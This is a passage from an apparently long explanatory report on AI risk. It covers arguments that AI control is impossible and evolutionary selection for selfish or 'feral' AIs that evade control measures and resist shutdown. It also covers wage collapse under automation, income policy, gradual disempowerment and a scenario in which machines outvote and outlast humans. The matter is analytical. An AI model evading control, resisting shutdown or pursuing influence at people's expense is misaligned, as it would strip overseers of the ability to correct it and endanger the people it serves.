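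Ellen accepts that engineers might build an AI that pursues specified goals in familiar situations. Ellen's deeper claim is that alignment would have to include caring for everything people need to live, in every situation they might meet, and that building such an AI is physically impossible. Meeting basic needs doesn't obviously require that much. People can survive a range of temperatures and diets, so the AI has to keep certain quantities within limits, and it can correct them when they drift. It might fail, but being unable to foresee everything doesn't make failure inevitable.

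### Limits on growth, and unlimited time

An AI also has some control over *r*. Parts can spread only if they get energy, materials and factory time, and an AI could ration all three. It could cap the number of machines, or stop any part from approving its own replacement. One commenter on Petillo's post suggested that a careful AI would take on less than it could manage and use the spare resources for backups.

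Ellen answered that a more intelligent system has more components, and that the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of components. A thousand parts form 499,500 possible pairs, and a million parts form about 500 billion. But engineers routinely limit which parts can affect each other. Dividing the thousand parts into 100 isolated groups of ten leaves only 4,500 pairs within the groups. Perfect isolation is impossible, since parts share at least power and heat, but designers can partly control how many interactions matter. A less careful rival could still outcompete a restrained AI, but that problem would come from competition, and the nine steps are supposed to hold even for an AI with no rivals.

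Another commenter suspected that the proofs rely on infinite time, in which everything possible eventually happens. Petillo denied this, and Landry has estimated that selection would destroy the ecosystem in less than 500 years. The time limit matters. If an AI has a one in a thousand chance of losing control each year, its chance of doing so within 500 years is about 39%. If the yearly chance is one in a trillion, the chance over the next billion years is only about 0.1%, and by then the Sun will probably have made the Earth too hot for life. Both AIs would certainly fail given unlimited time, but so would every other safeguard, including whatever now keeps people from destroying themselves. An argument that needs unlimited time therefore wouldn't help anyone decide whether to build an AI.

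An AI that realised it was losing control might also shut itself down, as in the story of the villager and the werewolf. Petillo thinks this would be much easier in a laboratory than after the AI had spread around the world. Parts that were hard to switch off would survive, so a late shutdown could favour the parts that the AI most needed to remove. An AI therefore has good reason to look into the problem early, before it has much to dismantle.

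### The state of the proof

No one has published a mathematical proof of step 5. Petillo reports that at least some researchers consider the whole argument provable, but puts the proof of this step outside the scope of the summary. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen said that people first had to understand the shape of the argument, and compared the situation to a mathematician covering a whiteboard with unfamiliar symbols. Ellen also mentioned Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which needed a new way of reasoning too, but Gödel published his proof and other mathematicians could check it.

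*Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, a project proposal from Ellen's group, acknowledges that Landry had formalised his reasoning in computer programs and his own analytical language, in a form that other researchers could not readily use, and that nobody had yet constructed a theorem in mathematical notation. The philosopher Anders Sandberg suggested a toy model in which simple functions stand in for the AI and for the system that keeps it aligned. The functions differ in complexity and in "hashiness", meaning how thoroughly they scramble information. The aim was to find when the alignment system can no longer keep the AI's output acceptable. The proposal left the claim that AI converges on extinction for later work, so even a complete success would have proved only that control is insufficient.

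In 2025, the reading list for a *Limits to Control Workshop* still described a paper on control limits by Sandberg and two colleagues as forthcoming. *Limits to Control*, an online description of the field last edited that July, lists impossibility theorems among the things researchers hope to discover and verify.

Published work does identify real limits on control, but they are weaker than the claim in step 5. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) describes a result by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd that limits how much control a given amount of information can provide. Each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's disorder by at most one bit more than it could have without that information. Establishing step 5 would also require calculating how much control it takes to keep people alive and showing that no AI could have that much.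 In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider argues that complete control, which she defines as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, is unattainable, but people could be perfectly safe with much less control than that.

The argument therefore remains a conjecture. It is right that an aligned AI has to stay aligned while it rebuilds itself, a requirement that is easy to overlook, but nothing published shows that meeting it is impossible.

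### Hendrycks's weaker claim

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that selection makes selfish AI likely, though he does not claim that control is impossible. In his 2024 lecture slides, he reasons that natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour and may be a dominant force in AI development, so future AI agents will have selfish tendencies. "Selfish" here means having traits that increase an AI's influence at people's expense, whatever the AI intends. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of an AI that helps people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand.

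Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, some must leave more descendants than others, and the traits that help them do so must be heritable. AI development meets all three, because there are many systems, some are more successful, and developers copy features of the successful ones.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out that dog breeding meets the conditions too. A breeder who keeps only the gentlest puppies gets gentle dogs, and AI companies have strong reasons to keep the models that do as they are told. Boudry and Friederich add that developers borrow ideas from one another and redesign systems from scratch, so AI doesn't evolve through small inherited changes as animals do. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be very dangerous if they "went feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

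In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. But they are less reassured by domestication. They argue that farmers bred animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, which didn't make the animals harder to control, whereas developers are breeding AIs for intelligence, the trait that lets humans control other species. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes and answers these passages.

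Boudry replies that chess programs now play far better than grandmasters without having become any harder to control. This is weak evidence about AI agents, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent can run software and use the internet. Boudry's stronger argument is that intelligence and a desire to dominate are separate traits, and that breeders can select for one without the other.

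Müller and colleagues also object that no single breeder is in charge. A company may select for docility, but the platforms that use its models may select for engagement, and criminals may select for skill at hacking. Boudry answers that selection by many breeders is still breeding, and compares the results to cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive. This offers little reassurance about basic needs, because domestication makes an AI useful to whoever is selecting it, and tobacco companies profited from a product that killed many of their customers.

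The two sides agree that feral AIs would be hard to eradicate. Unless a control measure is completely effective, the AIs that survive it will tend to be those best at evading it, just as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria behind. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. But a self-sustaining AI, unlike a parasite, could survive the extinction of its hosts. Boudry acknowledges in a footnote that humans exterminated several large animals during the last ice age, but he thinks feral AIs would do less well because they would have to compete with domesticated ones.

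*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) appeals to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A separate letter, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), calls for a measurable way to tell when an AI system's ability to evolve is great enough to need special controls. Without one, it is hard to say how close any system is to going feral.

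### When selection would favour helping people

Selection can also push AI towards helping people. Lo and Zhao model families of AI systems that share software and infrastructure, so one failure can hit a whole family at once. If humans prefer to restore the systems that have helped them, helping uses resources in normal times but improves a family's chances of recovering after a disaster.

Suppose humans can tell perfectly which systems have helped, and offer no reward except restoration. The share of systems that selection would lead to help people is then:

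share = q/k − (1 − q) × a

Here *q* is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle of training and deployment, and *k* is the fraction of its resources a system gives up by helping. The variable *a* is the AI family's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of humans' ability to restore it. The share can't go below zero or above one.

If failures happen in 2% of cycles and helping takes 5% of resources, selection favours helping by 40% of AI systems, provided that they can't restore themselves at all. That share falls to about 16% if they are a quarter as good at this as humans, and to zero once they are 41% as good. At the same failure rate and resource use, even if the AIs depend on humans completely, selection eliminates helping unless people judge correctly more than about 78% of the time.

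This undermines the idea that selection among AIs must favour harming people, but the protection is fragile. Lo and Zhao find that humans may stop making the effort to judge AIs, because everyone benefits from that effort, including people who make none. If humans instead restrict the systems they judge selfish, heavy penalties can favour systems that merely look helpful. Any alignment produced this way may also fade once the restrictions end.

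Some helpful behavior might survive selection but be too little for people to live on. In the model, helpful AI activity makes the human population grow, selfish activity makes it shrink, and both effects increase with the number of AIs per person. The population can therefore decline even while many AIs continue to help. If the AIs can't restore themselves, the human population never falls to zero, because the AIs decline along with the people they depend on. Landry's argument begins with an AI that no longer depends on people. Lo and Zhao's results for that case are also discouraging, but their AIs don't plan ahead or try to preserve their own values, so the model can't show whether an AI that did both would keep its values.

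## Working out whether people could still afford to live

Even if every AI system obeyed its owner and no owner wished anybody harm, people who live on wages might be unable to buy food once machines could do any job that a person can. Economists call the lowest wage on which a worker can stay alive the subsistence wage. Wages below that level would be fatal only to people with no other income, and how far any income goes depends on what food, shelter and energy cost.

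### How AI workers could change wages

A standard formula for an economy's output is

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) and L is labour. A is productivity, which rises as technology improves, and a is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, which this example sets at one third. In a competitive market, employers pay workers about as much as one more worker would add to output:

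wage = (1 − a) × A × (K/L)^a

Workers with more equipment produce more, so wages rise with the amount of capital per worker.

AI that can do any job counts as labour in this formula. If it multiplies the supply of labour by 1,000 and capital stays the same, each worker has a thousandth as much equipment as before. The cube root of 1,000 is 10, so wages fall to a tenth of their previous level. But if capital also grows a thousandfold, each worker has as much equipment as before and wages don't change.

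Land is different, because nobody can build much more of it. If landowners receive 5% of all income, and labour and capital both grow a thousandfold on the same land, output grows only about 708-fold and wages fall by about 29%. To offset that fall, productivity would have to rise to about 1.4 times its old level, which would take 35 years at 1% a year.

| What grows a thousandfold | Land's share of income | Wages afterwards | Rise in productivity that would keep wages level |
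|---|---|---|---|
| Labour only | None | 10% of the old level | 10 times |
| Labour and capital | None | 100% | None needed |
| Labour and capital | 5% | 71% | 1.4 times |
| Labour and capital | 10% | 50% | 2 times |
| Labour and capital | 20% | 25% | 4 times |

A 5% share for natural resources is a reasonable place to start. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite an estimate of less than 5% of income, a share that has been fairly flat historically. But the formula keeps this share fixed no matter how scarce land becomes. If machines and crops both needed the same land and nothing could replace it, landowners could end up with a much larger share.

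The same percentage fall would also affect people very differently. Somebody who earns ten times the subsistence wage could lose half their income and still eat well, but somebody who earns one and a half times subsistence could not.

### Barnett's forecast and the replies

In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett guessed that human wages had about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence before 2045, and about a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical ones.

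Barnett worries that, in the short term, AI workers could multiply faster than the equipment they need. The world's supply of computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge job. But AI would also help build equipment and invent better technology, so Barnett thinks wages could keep rising for many years after AGI arrives.

The long-term argument is that technology can't improve for ever. Even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slowed, shortages of land and energy would pull wages down, as they did for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution. Hunger put a floor under wages then, because workers became scarcer when some of them starved. AI would remove that floor, because machines could replace the workers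 who died and would need only enough income to cover their energy and upkeep.

Technology almost certainly has physical limits, but they don't support a date as early as 2125, because productivity might grow for centuries before reaching them. So the forecast depends on AI either using up the possible improvements very quickly or multiplying faster than technology improves. Barnett presents the probabilities as guesses, which already allow for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer to deal with people.

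Machines have raised wages for two centuries, but that precedent applies only to AI that still needs people to work with it, not to AI that can do the whole job, including any new job the technology creates. Companies could still find customers if nobody earned wages, because the owners of the machines would have money to spend and companies could sell to one another.

The economist Philip Trammell argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that wages could rise or fall. Contrary to a common argument, he says, wages need not fall just because a robot can do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Electricity that could do that much work would be more valuable, so power companies would charge more for it. In his simplest models, wages reliably fall only if machines are close to perfect substitutes for people and a shortage of something, such as land, makes each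 extra worker less productive. Barnett replied that these were almost exactly the conditions in his own article, and that he found them fairly plausible. The two seem to agree on the economics and differ mainly on how likely those conditions are.

Trammell also describes how wages could fall without any shortage of land. Owners can use their capital either as tools for human workers or in factories that need no workers. If the factories become much more profitable, owners will move capital into them and leave workers with fewer tools. If capital earns a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people, a hundredfold rise in the factories' productivity would leave each worker with a thousandth of the tools and a tenth of the wage. Wages could still rise if the technology that helps people work improved as quickly as the factories did.

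### The automation threshold

Wages might rise for years and then fall suddenly. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat work as a large number of small tasks, which machines take over in order of difficulty. At first automation raises wages, because it makes the economy more productive while people are still scarce. Eventually too many people are competing for the few tasks that only people can do. People lose their scarcity value altogether at this threshold:

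share of tasks automated = (K/L) / (1 + K/L)

If an economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples with these amounts, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% by the time automation reaches the threshold. Rising wages early in automation would therefore be poor evidence that wages will stay high.

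Korinek and Suh also simulate how wages might change over time. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the end of that period. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large share of work, but some tasks are much harder to automate. Wages collapse there too, but they start to recover after about nine years, once the economy has built enough capital to make workers scarce again. Reserving enough jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges, could also keep wages growing.

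Adding a resource in fixed supply to the model makes the outlook worse. When that resource accounts for 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years and people lose their scarcity value after 25 years, even though machines never take over every task.

A collapse in these simulations means that a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital, which doesn't necessarily put wages below subsistence. Trammell objects that Korinek and Suh's method of working out how low wages would settle depends on an arbitrary choice about how to extend a model of today's economy to full automation, and that a different choice could give almost any answer. The threshold is a good reason to expect sudden changes, but we can't tell from it whether a worker could still buy food afterwards.

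### What it would cost to replace a worker

Restrepo (2025) concludes in *We Won't be Missed* that once AI can do all work, a worker's wage can't stay above the cost of the computing power that would replace them. If a company could replace a translator with computing power that rents for $3 an hour, it would have no reason to pay the translator more than that. If the rent fell to 30 cents, so would the most the company would pay. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) contains a similar result, in which the wage of replaceable workers equals the price of AI while companies are switching from workers to AI.

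Restrepo also shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before, as long as computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Some of them could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so in an efficient market they would stay in the AI economy only if they added at least as much to output there.

The result covers total wages, so some workers could still lose badly. It also fails if the people in the zone need land, since they would have to outbid the AI economy for it. Restrepo expects such losses to be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if AI didn't expand that supply, the sum of wages and land rents would still rise. Workers who owned neither land nor a share in the machines would be in danger.

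### Comparative advantage and working horses

A common reply to this is that people would still have a comparative advantage in something, meaning that they would give up less of other goods to produce it than a machine would, even if the machine were better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 1,000 reports or bake 100 loaves, while a person can write one report or bake one loaf. The machine gives up ten reports for each loaf, and the person gives up only one. Both sides can gain if the person bakes and the machine's owner trades reports for bread.

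But an hour of the person's baking saves only 36 seconds of machine time. If the machine rents for $2 an hour, that saving is worth two cents, and the person would earn 24 cents in a twelve-hour day. Epoch AI's article also argues, without these numbers, that people gain from trade because of comparative advantage but may not gain enough to buy food.

Machines might do some of the baking, too. Restrepo points out that if only people did some essential kind of work, its supply would stay fixed while everything else grew. Anyone who wanted the economy to keep growing would put machines to work on it as well.

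Comparative advantage guarantees that people who trade are no worse off than they would be if they didn't trade. This protects a farmer who could live off her own field. But someone who owns no land has no such alternative, so trade might leave them better off than they would be without it and still not give them enough to live on.

Working horses are the usual example of what can go wrong. After tractors and lorries arrived, there was probably always some work a horse could do, but once that work was worth less than the cost of feeding and stabling the horse, its owner had no economic reason to keep it. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect people to face similar competition. They argue that once machines can do all essential work, people will find jobs only while they can compete with machines on price, and that eventually they will not be able to.

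The comparison with horses is limited because horses didn't vote, receive pensions or own the tractors that replaced them, and people decided how many horses to breed. It fits someone quite well if their only asset is their ability to work, but rather badly if they have a house and a retirement fund.

### Income without wages

Kinder owners would do little to raise the market wage, so whether wages fall hardly depends on whose values AI serves. But lower wages need not lead to starvation, because kind owners could give away some of the proceeds and governments could tax owners who weren't kind.

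Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make wages collapse but leave most people much richer. They compare paid work with child labour, which became unnecessary as machines made families richer. They add that public social spending in developed countries has risen from under 10% of national output in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% now. They calculate that if output rose tenfold and American tax revenue rose with it, the United States could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. The essay appears on the website of Mechanize, a company that says it wants to bring about this future as soon as possible, so all three have a stake in the conclusion.

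The arithmetic supports their claim that there would be enough for everyone. If bare subsistence costs $1,000 per person a year, supporting 8 billion people would take $8 trillion, or about 8% of a world output of roughly $100 trillion. If output rose tenfold and necessities cost no more than before, it would take less than 1%.

A person could also live on a modest amount of capital. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts the net return on capital in the United States at about 6.5% a year without AI and 8.3% by 2030 in its most extreme scenario. Someone who needed $1,000 a year would have to own about $15,400 of capital at the lower return, or $12,000 at the higher one. A person with no capital would have no such income.

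Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people who own almost nothing before full automation might live dreary lives or even starve, but they think the risk is quite small, at least for citizens of high-income democracies, who are a minority of the world's population.

### Who owns the capital

Everybody has one brain, so the ability to work is spread fairly evenly, but capital is not. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues report that in the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. So even in a very rich country, many people would receive little from a boom in the value of AI companies.

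Barnett and colleagues cite Qatar as an example of how well a population can live on other people's work. Migrants make up about 94% of its workforce, and citizens receive minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month. Migrants are excluded from most of these benefits. In an automated economy, the workers would be machines that wouldn't need pensions, so a country could treat its citizens generously without depriving its workers. But it could still exclude foreigners, including people in countries that own hardly any machines.

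Those countries could lose their current income. Naked Capitalism's *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Large Increases in Prosperity* (2021) explains that dozens of developing countries escaped poverty by exporting natural resources or goods made with cheap labour. AI could remove the advantage of cheap labour. It could also produce more with fewer natural resources. The article warns that this could be deadly for countries that export those resources to pay for food.

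This seems to conflict with the fear that AI will use up the world's land and energy. If AI reduces demand for oil and copper, it hurts the countries that sell them but helps those that buy them. If it raises demand, exporters gain and poor importers lose. So whether a country would struggle to feed its people depends partly on what it sells, though one with neither resources nor machines could struggle either way.

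Foreign ownership can greatly reduce the share of income that a country's residents keep. Suppose automated factories in one country earn $100 billion a year and foreigners own 80% of them. Residents receive $20 billion. If the government taxes all the factories' income at 25% and shares out the revenue, residents keep $15 billion as owners and receive $25 billion as citizens. Their income doubles because foreign owners pay $20 billion of the tax. But the tax works only if the factories stay. It would raise nothing from an AI company that served the country from data centres abroad, so the government would have to tax that company's sales instead.

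### Taxes, basic income and shared ownership

Growiec and colleagues compare the main proposals for sharing the income from AI. Two of them would directly change what people receive. A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Universal basic capital gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital, for example through a public fund that holds shares in large companies. The other proposals are mostly ways to raise money for a basic income.

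| Policy | How it would support someone who owns nothing | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Everyone receives part of the income from capital | People who could sell their shares might end up with nothing again |
| Tax on capital, including computers and robots | Pays for a basic income | Owners may move their capital abroad |
| Permits to build computers and robots | The state sells the permits and shares out the money | Governments have to monitor what companies build |
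| Tax on the use of AI models | Pays for a basic income | AI software earns a shrinking share of income as it becomes abundant |
| Tax on land or energy | Pays for a basic income | Natural resources now earn only a small share of income |
| Tax on consumption | Pays for a basic income | It usually falls hardest on the poor, and may miss resources that machines use for other purposes |

Growiec and colleagues favour either universal basic capital or a basic income that governments fund from capital taxes and raise as capital income grows. They argue that in a fully automated economy almost all income would go to the owners of physical capital, such as computers and robots. A tax on AI software might therefore reduce inequality at first, but it would have little effect in the long run.

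They judge the policies by their effect on inequality, which doesn't show whether people can eat. In their model, foreign ownership can reduce inequality within a country by making everyone there poorer. Paying everyone the same amount wouldn't change inequality by their measure, but $1,000 a year could decide whether the poorest people survive. To protect subsistence, a basic income would have to keep up with the price of necessities, whether or not it kept up with the fortunes of AI companies.

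A land tax looks better by this standard than it does in the survey. If a shortage of land pushed wages down, it would also push land rents up, so the tax would raise the most money when people most needed it. Landowners also couldn't avoid the tax by moving their land abroad.

Growiec and colleagues report that trials of basic income have generally improved well-being and financial security without greatly reducing how much people work. But no country has adopted a basic income permanently, and a trial can't show how people would fare if nobody could go back to paid work.

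The transfers needed might be manageable. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the American economy in 2030 is 32% larger than it would have been without AI. A transfer of about 9% of output, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would keep the total income of workers in office, sales, management and professional jobs where it would have been without AI. Everyone else would still be more than 20% better off.

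Compensation could be harder to afford if AI replaced many workers without making their tasks much cheaper. If capital was also slow to grow, output might be only about 7% higher, and compensating the same workers would take 84% of the gain. The country could afford this in both cases, but that doesn't mean governments would keep paying people they no longer needed.

### The price of necessities

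Wage models usually measure a wage by how much it can buy of everything the economy produces, but a poor person spends much of their income on food. Suppose food triples in price and everything else becomes 90% cheaper. A family that spends $5,000 a year on food and $45,000 on other things could buy the same things for $19,500, so it is far better off. A person who has $2,000 and spends half of it on food would need $3,000 for the same meals, and would have to eat less even if everything else were free.

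*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2018) discusses how to save humanity from a "Malthusian destiny" that superhuman AI might bring. The economist Thomas Malthus argued that a population tends to grow until there is barely enough food to keep people alive. In an automated economy, the growing population could be machines, which would not need food but would compete with people for land and energy.

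As an illustration with round numbers, suppose a hectare of land produces 8 tonnes of wheat a year, which sell for $200 a tonne, and growing it costs $1,300. That leaves $300 for the landowner. The wheat contains enough calories for about 29 people, so each person's share costs about $55 a year.

Now suppose solar panels on the same hectare would produce 1,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, which sell for $40 each, and that the panels and their upkeep cost $38,000 a year. That would leave up to $2,000 a year for the landowner. To match that, a farmer would have to sell wheat for about $410 a tonne. If all farmers faced the same competition, a person's wheat would cost about $114 a year. This would hurt the very poor, but it wouldn't starve many people by itself.

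The danger comes if machines make electricity much more valuable. If each machine could do human work on the 100 watts that a human body uses, the hectare of panels would power about 1,100 of them. If their owners were willing to pay $140 per megawatt-hour and the panels still cost the same, the land would be worth $102,000 a year, and one person's wheat would cost about $3,600.

That price could last only if people ran out of other places to put panels. Deserts and roofs get plenty of sunlight and aren't used to grow wheat, and as companies covered them with panels, the price of electricity would fall back towards the cost of producing it. A government could also ban panels on good farmland. The example shows that obedient machines could price people out of food, but only if they had already used up an enormous amount of other land or governments let them take farmland sooner.

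Growiec and Prettner assume that energy won't limit economic growth, although they think AI and people could come into conflict over energy and raw materials. Even if there is enough energy for the economy to grow quickly, poor households might not be able to afford to heat their homes.

Some shortages would be temporary. Korinek and Suh expect microchips and the equipment that makes them to be the likely bottlenecks in the short term, but companies can build more of both, and more power stations too. A few years of high prices for chips or electricity would therefore be weak evidence of a permanent shortage. Those prices could still do serious harm, because families who can't afford heating can't wait years for new power stations to open.

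### Evidence from the economy in 2026

The American economy offers little evidence so far for testing these theories. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect about 14% of the work in the economy, and that people were using it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. They describe its effects on the labour market so far as relatively muted, with mixed evidence on starting wages in the most exposed jobs. These effects may stay small, or they may be the start of a much larger change.

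Wages in their 2030 scenarios depend on how quickly capital grows, which is consistent with the formula at the start of this section. In the extreme scenario, average wages end up 9.7% higher than they would have been without AI. They end up 9.2% lower if capital responds much more slowly, and 30% higher if it responds freely. None of these outcomes would bring an average American worker close to subsistence, but the model covers only the United States, stops in 2030 and leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

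Average wages also leave out people with no wage. Unemployment reaches 11.9% in the extreme scenario, compared with a normal rate of 3.8%. Wages for office, sales, management and professional work are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages for other work are about 34% higher. An accountant who could retrain as an electrician might do well, but one who couldn't might depend on savings or benefits long before average wages fell.

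By contrast, the theory that land and energy will eventually drive wages below subsistence predicts that the owners of land and energy will take a growing share of income. Growiec and colleagues report a flat share, which gives no sign of this yet. A lasting rise in that share, together with food prices growing faster than the incomes of the poor, would be much stronger evidence for the theory than a rise in unemployment, which could have many other causes.

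## Judging whether states and markets would protect people they no longer need

A rich automated economy could afford to feed everyone, but someone would have to keep choosing to do it. Most people now have some influence over that choice because employers need their work and governments need their taxes. Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could lose this influence little by little, without an AI takeover or anyone planning it. Losing it would mainly threaten people's security.

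### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues, who described the state funded by taxes on AI profits, make six claims, none of which depends on an AI disobeying anyone.

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence these systems in two ways. They act deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and they also supply the labour and thought that keep the systems running.
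3. If AI supplies the labour and thought instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a company uses its profits to change the law.
6. If this goes far enough, people will be unable to command resources or affect events, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

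The second claim, and the most original, is that governments and companies rarely notice how much they rely on people's cooperation, because they have never had to manage without it. An official who wants to shut down a newspaper needs police officers to enter the building, clerks to file the orders and technicians to take down the website. Any of them can refuse or delay, but obedient software would do all three jobs at once.

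The first claim may overstate how well present systems serve people. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection and adds that the rest of the argument relies on those systems being able to correct their mistakes. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) notes that billions of people cannot meet their essential needs even now. Many of them work hard at jobs that others depend on, so being needed does not guarantee a decent life, but that is no reason to expect better treatment once nobody needs them.

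### One loop, from taxes to votes

Suppose a democracy gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages. Companies then replace workers with AI, that revenue falls, and the government makes up the difference by taxing the profits of a few large AI firms. The finance minister now has more reason to worry about those firms moving abroad than about citizens losing their jobs, even though nobody has lost any rights.

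Schools then stop paying for themselves. Suppose an extra year of school costs the government $15,000 and adds $4,000 a year to a pupil's later wages. At a tax rate of 30%, the treasury gets back $1,200 a year. Over a 40-year career, discounted at 3% a year, that is worth about $27,700 today. If automation removes 90% of the wage gain, the treasury gets back only about $2,800. Parents will still want schools, and a government that answers to parents will still provide them.

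But governments may also have less reason to answer to parents. A government that cancels an election today needs soldiers and police to enforce the decision, and it risks a general strike. If drones patrol the streets and machines run the power stations, the government no longer depends on soldiers who could refuse orders or workers who could strike. Elections may continue, but the government could ignore the results at less risk to itself.

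The AI firms pay most of the taxes and can ask for something in return, such as lighter rules on replacing workers or lower spending on clinics. Each concession leaves the state with more machines and less need for people, and the cycle repeats.

Governments might not repress people just because doing so became easier. Few democratic governments hold elections only because they lack the means to repress people. Officials believe in the rules, courts enforce them, and rival politicians want their turn in power. The loop removes one of several obstacles to repression, and that obstacle would matter most under a leader who did not respect the others.

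### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose their influence over the economy and the state. In absolute disempowerment, they lose so much influence that they can no longer secure food, shelter or safety.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes something close to the relative kind, in which people remain numerous and prosperous but lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, with no realistic way to regain it. Parliaments could still meet and pass laws. The paper represents human influence as a number from 0 to 1, but acknowledges that this number doesn't show how influence is distributed. For example, ten owners might control everything and leave 8 billion people without any influence.

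Relative disempowerment wouldn't leave anyone hungry, but it would already make people insecure, because they would depend on somebody else's goodwill. Whether it became absolute would depend on what those in control wanted and whether competition left them free to be generous.

### A story in which nobody means to kill anyone

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how most of humanity could starve without anyone intending it. In its scenario, humanoid robots become common in 2027, and many people befriend them because they listen patiently and keep secrets. Within a few years, some countries give robots legal rights, and robots take over nearly all work. Robots come to outnumber people as consumers and voters. Land then earns more from solar panels and other machine infrastructure than from crops, so farmland disappears.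 A few years after the world gives up agriculture, most of the remaining humans have died of starvation or other side effects of the machine economy.

Critch and Tsimerman deliberately propose no solutions, but people in their story could have chosen differently at nearly every stage.

| Stage | How people could have stopped it |
|---|---|
| Owners and developers have robots argue that they are sentient, and courts and legislatures grant them rights | Forbid that kind of training, or protect robots from cruelty without letting them own property or vote |
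| Politicians promise to rubber-stamp an AI adviser's decisions, and later AI systems hold office themselves | Vote against such candidates, and reserve public office for humans |
| Robots join the workforce as legal persons and keep or give away what they earn | Tax those earnings to support people, or keep the machines under human ownership |
| Robots outnumber human voters | Keep the vote for humans, or limit how many voting robots anyone can build |
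| Landowners replace crops with solar panels | Protect farmland and build up food reserves, if people still have enough votes |
| People protest, and machines kill those who turn violent | Almost nothing by now, though people could earlier have kept control of armed machines |

The vote is probably the most important of these. Extending it to robots would differ from every earlier extension because factories could produce new voters on demand. Suppose a country has 100 million human voters and 1 million robot voters, and the number of robots doubles every year. Robots would be in the majority after seven years.

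Even then, the robots would have to want this outcome, or at least not mind it. In the story, the moral argument for keeping humans alive has little political influence, but Critch and Tsimerman don't explain why machines that people had trained to be good friends would care so little. An electorate of robots with even a modest concern for people would keep some farms. So the story depends more on the robots' values than its title of "unintentional" omnicide suggests. The story also works only if every country makes the same mistakes, or if careless countries overpower careful ones.

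### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine similarly argue that governments and companies look after people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. AI that can do all work would remove the first reason and might weaken the second. Drago and Laine call the resulting loss of any incentive to invest in people the intelligence curse.

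"The Intelligence Curse" takes its name from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A state that lives mainly on income from such resources is called a rentier state. It can pay its bills without educating its people, as long as the oil is still exported.

Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil in two respects. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to run its army and ministries. They are not persuaded by the common reply that people will always want human teachers, because they think governments would have no incentive to pay those teachers.

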